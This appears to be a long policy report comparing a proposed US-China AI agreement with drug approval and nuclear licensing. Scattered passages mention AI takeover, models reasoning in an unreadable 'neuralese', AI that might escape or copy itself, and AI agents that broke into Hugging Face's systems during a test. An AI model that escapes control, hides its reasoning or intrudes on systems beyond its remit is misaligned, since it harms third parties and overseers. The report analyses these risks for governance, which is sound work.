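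| If the deal breaks in | Computing power since 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 10² times as much | 5² = 25 times as fast | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10⁴ times as much | 5⁴ = 625 times as fast | About 14 hours |

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so the fivefold rule is a guess. The last row is especially uncertain because it extends the rule over four orders of magnitude. But even a much weaker effect would leave people very little time to react. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion.

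How bad this is depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster hardly matters. But Plan A could make things much worse if the risk of extinction was only 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, because the plan would supply those chips.

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem and proposed compute destruction to address it. Forethought doubts that this would work, because inspectors might need days to detect a breach, and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. The cheating country might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or prepared to defend its data centres. The arrangement becomes harder with more than two powers, because if Europe caught up, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's data centres.

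Forethought's greatest worry is that the other country would choose not to retaliate. China might leave America's data centres alone to save its own, just as nuclear powers refrain from attacking because they fear retaliation. Retaliating would also leave China much weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%, but if only the reserves survived, the shares would be 80% and 8%. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which a cheater could use to rebuild and which by then make up most of the physical economy.

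One possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. But this would mean trusting AI with a decision to use force, possibly years before the alignment research was finished.

Forethought would rather begin by banning new chips and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and more efficient models may reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read, whereas large models can reason in ordinary text. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either. Its best argument is that governments that start with few chips can allow more later, whereas reversing a chip buildout would mean destroying enormously valuable property.

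Forethought also worries that Plan A would help China. The plan would make algorithms public and bring China's computing power close to America's, leaving China far better placed to win a race if the agreement failed. Forethought still thinks the plan's basic logic is sound, and that the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

### Who approves the safety case

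Plan A's gates depend on officials refusing weak safety cases, which they will be under pressure to accept. In the scenario, most Americans have lost their jobs by the late 2030s and live on a dividend linked to the amount of computing power. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later. A regulator who held back a new model because of a worrying flaw could delay the next rise in everyone's income.

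The plan's main protection against bad safety cases is that companies publish their research, so foreign governments and independent scientists can see what a case leaves out, and rivals have a reason to point it out. The group also hopes that trustworthy AI forecasters will help voters and politicians foresee the consequences of their choices. Both would make it harder to approve a bad case quietly. But a critic who spots a flaw can't block approval unless the agreement provides a way to do so.

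The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the agreement is weak on this point. Real agreements narrow what the parties may bargain over, as the World Trade Organization does with its procedure for settling disputes. If the two powers settle each question according to their strength at the time, Plan A gives them better information for a struggle they would have had anyway. With a precise voting rule, a company would at least know whose approval it needs, and a country that objected would have something to appeal to, though the rule wouldn't make officials competent.

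### The political starting point

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. An agreement that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. Verification can show that both sides are keeping an agreement but doesn't help them reach one.

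A reader of the launch post identified two more assumptions. The first is that by about 2028, American leaders will believe that superintelligence is coming and that their AI policy therefore depends on China, although most politicians treat AI policy and China as separate subjects. The second is that they will leave AI companies in private hands. A government frightened enough to sign such a treaty might prefer to take the companies over, and voters who dislike them could find that more appealing than a complicated agreement.

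In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). But Gewirtz and Sheehan judged that month that neither country was ready to slow down (*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, 2026). Americans may be more willing, since 64% of adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC thought AI was developing too fast (cited in josefely, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 2026).

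Even if Plan A happened, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, and he calls it playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combined with the group's estimate of a 5–20% chance of adoption, this leaves only about a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. He defends the plan on the grounds that every alternative he knows is worse.

### Acting alone, or without an agreement

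A single company can't carry out Plan A, and a single government can carry out only part of it. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers build heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. The two countries wouldn't have to agree on the whole deal in advance, but the United States would be restricting its companies before China had promised anything. He suggests starting with chip tracking, whistleblower protection and a limit on research, such as a requirement that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers.

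In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, his colleague Lifland (2026) has since called on companies to begin slowing down as soon as possible. They would regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety work and customers, and independent auditors would check the reports. Without such audits, a company could evade almost any limit on research by using unmonitored computers.

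In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) add a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from about two thirds to a fifth and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra checks could limit the auditors' error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. They don't think a year's delay would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and say the time should be used to set up either Plan A or Plan S, a much more complete halt of the kind MIRI proposes. In the launch discussion, a defender of Plan A conceded that Plan S "might even be better".

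If governments never agree, Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would fall back on what he calls Plan C, his own combination of several of the group's plans. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the others allows. They would use that time for alignment research with the most capable AI they dare to use. Just before a less careful rival would release a superintelligence, they would release one that they hope is aligned. Alexander calls this dangerous and would much prefer a global pause. But he objects to demands that careful companies stop immediately and alone, because they would then have no lead left to use if the race continued. The leads in his examples are two and six months, whereas Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment would probably take more than a year.

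### The November forecasts

The scenario's dates already look late. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Everyone who worked on the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The scenario's agreement comes in 2029. If the new forecast is right, even the extra year from a cap on research would end before then.

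The group used 2029 because the story needed a concrete date, and never treated it as a target. It wrote that it would like to see something like Plan A soon because it didn't know how much time was left. The steps could start earlier and happen in the same order, but some of them can't go much faster. For example, if the monitoring equipment takes one to two years, a government that began in December 2026 would have it between late 2027 and late 2028.

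An agreement before then would have to be cruder. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the new equipment would later allow the data centres to reopen. The two governments' first agreement would then look more like Plan S than Plan A, and it would cut off AI services that more than a billion people now use.

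## Stage gates in drug development

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The drug must pass several gates before that, and the system has worked in roughly this form since the 1960s. People who want stricter rules for AI often point to this system. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that led to today's AI, called for an FDA-style approval process for AI (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). Whether such a process would work for AI depends on why gates work for drugs.

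### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Drug companies start with far more compounds than they could test in people. For each drug the FDA approves, some 5,000 to 10,000 compounds fail, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2014). If a compound looks promising after laboratory and animal studies, the company sends the FDA an Investigational New Drug application with the study results, its manufacturing methods and plans for the first human trials.

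Human testing has three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose the body can tolerate. In Phase 2, they give it to patients and look for side effects and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 trials are large enough to show whether the drug works. The participant numbers in the table come from *Step 3*, FDA's public guide to clinical research.

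| Next step | Who decides | What the company has to show | People exposed | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | FDA | Human testing is reasonably safe | 20 to 100 | No trial until the company fixes the problem |
| Phase 2 | Company, unless the FDA objects | People can tolerate the drug | Up to several hundred | Company drops the drug or tries another dose |
| Phase 3 | Company, often with FDA advice | Signs of benefit at a tolerable dose | 300 to 3,000 | Company drops the drug or tries another disease |
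| Sale | FDA | The drug is safe and effective for its stated use | Everyone who takes it | No sale, but the company can reapply with more evidence |
| Staying on sale | FDA | Nothing new, unless the FDA requires more studies | Everyone who takes it | New warnings or withdrawal |

The company bears the burden of proof until the drug goes on sale, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the FDA can refuse a drug because tests show that it is unsafe or because there is "insufficient information" to tell. An unclear result therefore keeps the drug off the market, which makes approval a stage gate.

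Before testing a drug in humans, a company must submit its evidence to the FDA, but the trial may begin if the agency raises no objection within 30 days. The company doesn't need separate FDA approval to move from one phase to the next. It tells the agency about each new trial and decides for itself whether the drug is worth the expense.

Even Phase 3 can miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of seeing no case (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will suffer the side effect. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after approval and can require further studies, known as Phase 4. It can also withdraw its approval if new evidence means that the drug is "not shown to be safe", under *P.L. 75–717* (1938, as amended), the main federal drug law. The agency doesn't have to prove that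 the drug is dangerous. But after approval the stage gate becomes a tripwire, because sales continue until the agency acts.

This last part of the system is weaker than the rest. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Companies have much less reason to finish these studies quickly once they can sell the drug.

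### Holds and stopping rules

The FDA can also impose a clinical hold, an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. It may do so if participants face unreasonable risks or the investigators aren't qualified. In Phases 2 and 3, it may also do so if the trial's design clearly can't answer its research question. During a hold, the company may not give the drug to anyone new, and patients already taking it normally have to stop, though the FDA can make an exception if stopping would put them in danger.

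A clinical hold is a tripwire with a clear restart procedure. The FDA sends the company a detailed explanation within 30 days of the order, according to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024). Once the company has answered every objection, the agency must reply within 30 days. If the hold lasts more than a year, the application may become inactive. If the FDA terminates the application, the company must end its trials and recall or dispose of unused supplies, according to eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*. AI developers' policies, by contrast, mostly let the developer decide whether its own new safeguards are adequate.

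Large trials usually have a second tripwire, an independent data monitoring board made up mainly of doctors and statisticians. Patients and their doctors often don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, so they can't see a pattern of harm. The board looks at the results for each group at planned intervals. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is causing harm, if it has already proved so beneficial that withholding it would be unfair, or if the trial has little chance of showing a benefit.

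In December 2006, the board for a trial of torcetrapib, a Pfizer cholesterol drug, found that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in a control group of about the same size. If the drug had no effect on survival, a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Pfizer stopped the trial of about 15,000 patients and abandoned the drug. Torcetrapib had passed Phases 1 and 2, so the earlier gates hadn't caught the problem.

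Boards need to set their rules in advance, because a board that looks at the data often enough will eventually see an alarming result by chance. If a board accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at each look, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% over five looks. Statisticians therefore usually require stronger evidence at the early looks.

### Gates that protect the company's money

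The company's decisions between phases are business decisions as well as medical ones. In the 1980s, Robert Cooper, a Canadian management researcher, developed a general method for such decisions, which he called Stage-Gate. A company divides a project into increasingly expensive stages, and senior managers meet before each one to compare the results so far with criteria agreed in advance. They can let the project go ahead, kill it, hold it or recycle it, which means sending the team back to redo some of the work. A kettle maker developing a quieter kettle might kill the project if customers don't care about noise, hold it until the engineers have finished a more urgent model, or recycle it if the prototype leaks.

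AI developers' policies mostly provide for continuing or pausing a project. Anthropic's former promise to delete a model's weights if it couldn't secure them was a rare provision for ending one.

Some evidence suggests that Stage-Gate improves results, but it isn't strong. Much of it comes from surveys in which Cooper and his colleagues compared companies with good and bad records in new products. The successful companies were more likely to have a disciplined process with real decisions to stop projects, but well-run companies probably do many other things better too. Sethi and Iqbal found in a 2008 study in the *Journal of Marketing* that strict gates could harm unusually novel products, because teams became less flexible and failed to learn during development.

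AstraZeneca provides a more direct test. After a poor run, the company began to judge each drug project against five questions, such as whether it had the right biological target and the right patients. Its researchers reported in 2018 that the share of drug candidates that got through Phase 3 had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. However, this is one company's account of its own reforms, and some recovery was likely anyway after such a bad period.

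### Why so many failures still produce medicines

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports success rates from 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against three diseases counts three times.

| Step | Success rate | Left from 1,000 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 132 |
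| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 73 |
| FDA review | 91.8% | 67 |

Multiplying the rates gives 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, so about one programme in fifteen reaches the market. The rate was 10.4% in a 2014 analysis. It seems to have stopped falling, as Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that industry-wide rates did not change from 2024 to 2025. The exact figure depends on the method, and Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, warn that calculations based on rates for each phase can be biased. *Six decades of evidence* reports that between about 80% and 91% of drugs that enter trials have failed since the 1960s.

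Of the 933 failures in the table, only 6 come at the FDA's final review. Companies stop nearly all the others themselves, sometimes because the drug is harmful but often because it doesn't work or wouldn't sell. They also stop drugs earlier than they used to. The success rate in Phase 1 fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for signs of benefit in that phase. The FDA's power to refuse approval still influences these early decisions, because a company that expects a refusal has little reason to pay for a Phase 3 trial.

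Despite these odds, 79 new drugs reached patients somewhere in the world in 2025, Roland reports. The industry can reject most candidates because it has thousands of them. If each independently had a 6.7% chance of success, ten candidates would give an even chance of at least one medicine, and 44 would give a 95% chance. Real candidates are less independent. For example, many companies spent years on Alzheimer's drugs that attacked the same protein, and most of those drugs failed.

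The industry can also accept stage gates because stopping is safe. The remaining supply of an abandoned drug sits in a store room and harms nobody. Patients may lose a treatment that would have helped them, which is a real drawback of slow or overly strict gates. IQVIA (2026) puts the median time from the first human trial to approval at ten years in 2025. But a patient who gets no new drug is usually no worse off than before.

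### The plan behind each drug

Besides running tests, a drug company writes a target product profile early in development, describing the medicine it hopes to end up with. In a 2007 draft guidance, the FDA suggested organising the profile like the product's eventual label, covering the disease, patients, dose, benefits and side effects. Many profiles give both a target and a minimum that would still make the drug worth having.

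Suppose a company is developing a daily tablet for adults who have migraines on at least eight days a month. It hopes that the tablet will prevent three of those days, but would settle for one and a half, provided that no more than 1 patient in 20 gives up because of side effects. The company then writes a clinical development plan, which describes how to get there:

1. Give the drug to 60 healthy volunteers to find the highest tolerable dose.
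2. Test three doses on 300 patients, and continue only if at least one dose meets the minimum.
3. Run two trials of 900 patients each, since the FDA expects adequate data from two large, controlled trials.
4. If the effective dose causes too many side effects for daily use, test the drug as a treatment for single attacks.

This is an affirmative plan for one product. The profile describes the end state, the development plan describes the route and a branch, and the company uses the gates to decide when to continue. If the tablet prevents only half a day of migraine a month in the second trial, the company will probably stop, even though the drug is harmless and has some effect.

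A drug company, however, doesn't need a plan for the whole world's medicines. Each company can fail without endangering anyone else, and patients benefit if any of them succeeds. A developer working toward superintelligence can't assume either, so a plan for one model would cover much less of the problem than a plan for one drug does.

### Thalidomide and TGN1412

The best-known success of the FDA's gate was keeping thalidomide off the US market. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, when the law let an application take effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the doctor who reviewed the application for the FDA, thought the evidence was thin and later worried about reports of nerve damage. She repeatedly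 returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, several thousand of them in West Germany, which had less than a third of the US population.

Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first refused the application. She refused because Merrell hadn't shown that thalidomide was safe, and this protected Americans from a danger nobody had thought to list. A tripwire would probably have let the drug through. This is a reason to prefer stage gates for AI when developers might have overlooked an important risk.

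But the gate covered only sales. Companies didn't yet need the FDA's permission to test drugs on people, so Merrell sent thalidomide tablets to more than a thousand doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The FDA later counted 17 affected children in the United States. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and the new rules required companies to apply before they began human trials. The law also ended automatic approval and required evidence that a drug works.

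A gate before human testing can also fail. In March 2006, doctors at a research unit in London gave six healthy volunteers TGN1412, an antibody intended for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The British regulator had approved the trial, and the dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Staff dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart, which was too short an interval to see how the first man reacted before dosing the last. Within a day all six were in intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

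Researchers later found that certain immune cells in the monkeys lacked the protein that the antibody acts on, so the animal tests could never have revealed the danger. Regulators responded by recommending much lower starting doses, based on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, and by having researchers treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others. These measures limit how many people a wrong prediction can hurt, even if predictions don't improve.

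### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Hinton argues that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it can sell anything, which costs around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least as much, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). The US government briefly seemed interested in something similar. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said in an interview reported by Fortune that the White House was studying a process for releasing AI models after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

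The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. Under Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licences for new models. Officials may learn that a model is dangerous, but the order doesn't let them keep it off the market.

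Other proposals differ in when a regulator could block an AI system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on 4 December, would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy AI systems that could pose serious threats, and would ban the most dangerous ones. A draft bill from Anthropic would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Drug law has no such minimum, and the FDA can refuse a tablet that might damage a few patients' livers. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the government could soon agree on a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises US stockbrokers.

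### Where AI differs from drugs

Carpenter and Ezell define FDA-style regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. They think the conditions that make this work for drugs may not yet exist for AI, though they don't consider such regulation impossible for AI.

An AI model can be dangerous before its release. A thief could steal the weights, the developer could use the model to run its own research, or the model could cause damage during a test. A gate at the point of sale would come too late to prevent any of these, just as the FDA's review before sale came too late for the Americans who took thalidomide in trials. Some proposals therefore put the gate earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually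 need approval before they begin. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers separate gates for training, for releasing a model's weights and for giving customers access. A gate before training would work more like the FDA's review before human trials than its review before sale.

An early gate still needs a safe way to run the test. In the TGN1412 trial, the drug could directly poison only the people who took it, and they had agreed to take part. But when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during one of OpenAI's tests, they harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. A failed trial of a superintelligence could put everyone at risk. Starting with a small group of users limits the harm from a model that gives bad medical advice, but it offers little protection against one that might escape or copy itself.

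Drug trials also don't measure what people might do with a drug to hurt others. The essay *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, accepts this as a limit of the comparison. Opioid painkillers show how much misuse can matter. The FDA approved OxyContin in 1995 on evidence from patients who took it as directed, but many people later crushed the tablets to get a stronger dose. Misuse is one of the main dangers an AI regulator would be trying to prevent.

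Stage gates are also harder to apply to AI models because the models have so many uses. The FDA approves a drug for a stated disease, and its reviewers know many of the ways drugs go wrong, such as liver damage. A general-purpose model has no short list of uses, and customers can change what it does by giving it new tools or further training. Carpenter and Ezell ask when a modified model should count as a new product that needs fresh approval. They also doubt that regulators could assign useful probabilities to disasters that have never happened. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

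The small number of frontier developers would make a regulator's job easier, because inspectors could know every company and could notice large training runs by the computing power they use. But drug regulators benefit from having thousands of candidates, whereas the few AI companies build their models by similar methods, so one unsolved problem might cause all of them to fail. Each company also has enough money and influence to make it politically difficult to refuse approval for long.

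Finally, rejecting a model doesn't stop rivals from building a similar one. If the FDA refuses a drug, a competitor must pass the same review to sell the same compound in the United States. A foreign AI developer may face no review, and its model could harm people in countries that had refused to allow it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters much more for AI than for drugs. As an encouraging precedent, they note that European countries once had looser drug rules than the United States, but gradually raised their own standards instead of pulling American ones down.

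### The case for trying it anyway

Supporters can reply that drug regulation didn't begin with good tests either. From 1906, the US government could inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but it had no general power to review new drugs before sale until 1938. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the methods of modern trials developed alongside the regulator's powers. Companies needed the FDA's approval, so the FDA could insist on better experiments, which gave researchers a reason to develop them. A gate for AI might similarly create demand for tests that nobody has much reason to pay for now.

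It could also change how much developers spend on safety. The physician's essay estimates that drug companies put 50–90% of their research budgets into safety and quality, compared with a low single-digit percentage at AI companies. The comparison is rough because the drug figure includes spending on failed candidates and much of the cost of showing that drugs work. But even a much smaller gap would suggest that AI developers could afford far more testing.

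The essay also proposes treating safety tests as experiments that need an adequate sample size. If 3,000 independent teams try to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, a regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such teams would succeed. If each team had a million dollars to spend, the experiment would cost about $3 billion. A regulator would learn much more from this than from a few experts trying for a week. But a low rate of bad outcomes is less reassuring for AI than for a drug, because one successful team can publish its method for thousands of others to copy, whereas an allergic reaction doesn't spread from one patient to others.

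The essay argues that if a company can't test everything a general-purpose model might do, it should sell the model for fewer uses. A regulator could approve a model for translating documents but not for running a laboratory. Companies would lose some of the flexibility that makes these models valuable, and the regulator would need to check that the restrictions worked. For today's models, this is probably the most useful idea to take from drug approval, because products could then reach the public without proof that they are safe for every purpose.

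Stage gating helps less with a system capable enough to get around its restrictions. Drug regulators also learned much from disasters that society survived. Congress passed the 1938 law after a toxic medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, and it tightened the law after thalidomide. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI risks might leave conditions that are hard to recover from, so a regulator might not get to improve its rules after the first failure.

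## Licensing, shutdown and waste in nuclear power

Abandoning a drug is usually safe, but shutting down a nuclear reactor doesn't immediately make it safe. The core can still melt soon after shutdown, and the used fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Nuclear regulators therefore have to ask how a plant will reach a safe condition after shutdown and where its waste will end up, as well as whether it is safe to switch on.

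### One licence or two

In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the two approval stages that nearly all of today's plants passed. To get a construction permit, a company submits a safety analysis of the plant's design, its site and possible accidents. NRC staff consider factors such as the size of the nearby population, how the ground would behave in an earthquake and whether the company has the skill to run a reactor. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives its opinion, and the public can take part in a hearing. The company later applies for an operating licence with a report on the final design and the emergency procedures, and much of the review happens again.

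A company could therefore spend billions of dollars on a plant before knowing whether it would be allowed to run it. In January 1984, a licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the owner's checks on contractors' work. The owner got the licence later that year, after further inspections and hearings.

In 1989 the NRC added a route that settles more questions at the start. A combined licence allows a company to build a plant and, on certain conditions, to run it. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out and the result each must give. For example, a pump may have to deliver a certain flow of water. The plant can't start until the NRC has verified that it meets every criterion, and anyone who wants a hearing at that point must show that the plant has failed or will fail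 one of them. Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to go through the whole process. It received its licence in February 2012, and the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)* records that the agency found all the criteria met on 3 August 2022.

The NRC rarely refuses a license outright. According to its figures from the early 2000s, about 100 plants had entered the licensing process without completing it, almost as many as were then operating. In many cases, the companies gave up because costs had risen and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected. In January 2022, however, the NRC denied Oklo's application to build a small reactor called Aurora because the application contained too little information about possible accidents and safety systems. The NRC hadn't found the reactor dangerous, but missing information was enough for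 a denial, as it is with a new drug. Oklo was free to apply again.

### Part 53 and the pressure for speed

Both routes were designed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, but many newer designs use gas, molten salt or liquid metal. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) therefore created a third route, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants can still use either of the older routes. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Part 53 as less prescriptive. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, also from a law firm, explains that in return for more freedom over the design, applicants must build robust models of the risks and show that the plant meets performance-based safety criteria.

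The rules around Part 53 are still changing. In July 2026 the NRC proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades. A timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) schedules the final version for 29 December. Much of this activity follows from a May 2025 executive order that directs the agency to finish licensing decisions within 12 to 18 months, as the NRC noted when it proposed shorter hearings. Another rule, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), loosened the requirements for hearings required by law. In November the agency announced that it would focus the advisory committee's reviews on novel designs and the issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

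There is a reasonable case for these changes. Estimated risks for newer designs are at least ten times lower than for reactors now running, and a slow review of a safer plant can keep an older or dirtier one in service. But hearings and independent reviews also give people outside the agency a chance to find mistakes. The NRC can still refuse a licence, but the deadlines could make its review less thorough.

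### How safe is safe enough

The law requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define the term. For about two decades, regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of defence. They had no method for estimating the remaining risk until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the advisory committee urged the NRC to adopt numerical goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how it adopted them in 1986.

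The policy's general aim is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to people. It expresses this as two limits on the risk of death, each 0.1% of the risk people already face from other causes. Regulators also use two measures of the plant itself, which are easier to calculate because they don't depend on the wind or on where people live. One is core damage frequency, the expected number of times per year of operation that a reactor's fuel will overheat and be severely damaged.

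| What it measures | Benchmark | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death in an accident, for people within a mile | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | 1 in 2 million per year |
| Death from cancer, for people within ten miles | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes | 1 in 500,000 per year |
| Core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | Once in 10,000 years |
| Large release before people nearby can evacuate | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | Once in 100,000 years |

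The last two benchmarks are consistent if the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, fails in at most one in ten core-damage accidents (10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵).

The benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years applies to each reactor. If 100 reactors ran for 40 years at exactly this rate, the chance of at least one such accident would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%. The world's record is somewhat worse than the benchmark. Five large power reactors, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000. The comparison is crude, since a single tsunami caused three of the five accidents and only one of the reactors was American.

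A nuclear plant must comply with the NRC's detailed regulations, and the agency uses its numerical safety goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough. In 1990 it decided not to use the goals as licensing standards because the risk estimates were too uncertain. It also recognised that safety depends heavily on how well people run a plant, which is hard to express as a number.

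### What the calculation depends on

Engineers estimate core damage frequency by tracing each sequence of failures that could end in damaged fuel and calculating how often it would happen. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 30 years. Each of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start 1 time in 50, and workers fail to restore power before the fuel overheats 1 time in 10. If these failures are independent, the sequence damages the core once in 30 × 50 × 50 × 10 = 750,000 years.

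Suppose that once every 1,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and disables both generators, and that workers then have a 50% chance of restoring power in time. Floods would damage the core once every 2,000 years, five times as often as the benchmark allows for all causes combined. An analyst who left out floods would get a reassuringly low estimate of the risk, even with correct arithmetic.

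So the method works only for a design that engineers understand well. They have to know its parts, how often each one fails, which failures can happen together, and how the fuel and water then behave. For ordinary reactors, they have decades of records on pumps and valves, as well as experiments on overheated fuel. Even so, the advisory committee warned in 1987 that the data were variable, that some important physical processes were imperfectly understood, and that every analysis would leave something out.

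Because of such gaps, regulators also require each plant to withstand a specified set of accidents and natural hazards, called its design basis. The set includes a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, even if calculations suggest this will almost never happen.

### Why a stopped reactor still needs cooling

Emergency shutdown is an effective tripwire. When sensors detect a dangerous condition, such as strong shaking or abnormal pressure, control rods enter the reactor within seconds and stop the chain reaction, without anyone having to approve the shutdown.

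The fuel stays hot, however, because the fragments of split atoms are themselves radioactive and go on releasing energy, known as decay heat. A common rule of thumb for it is

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t⁻⁰·² − (t + T)⁻⁰·²]

where P/P₀ is the heat as a share of full power, t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor ran beforehand. The table applies the formula to a reactor that ran for a year at 2,400 megawatts of heat, about the size of Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima. More detailed calculations give somewhat higher figures for the first hours.

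| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 153 megawatts |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 65 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 26 megawatts |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 11 megawatts |

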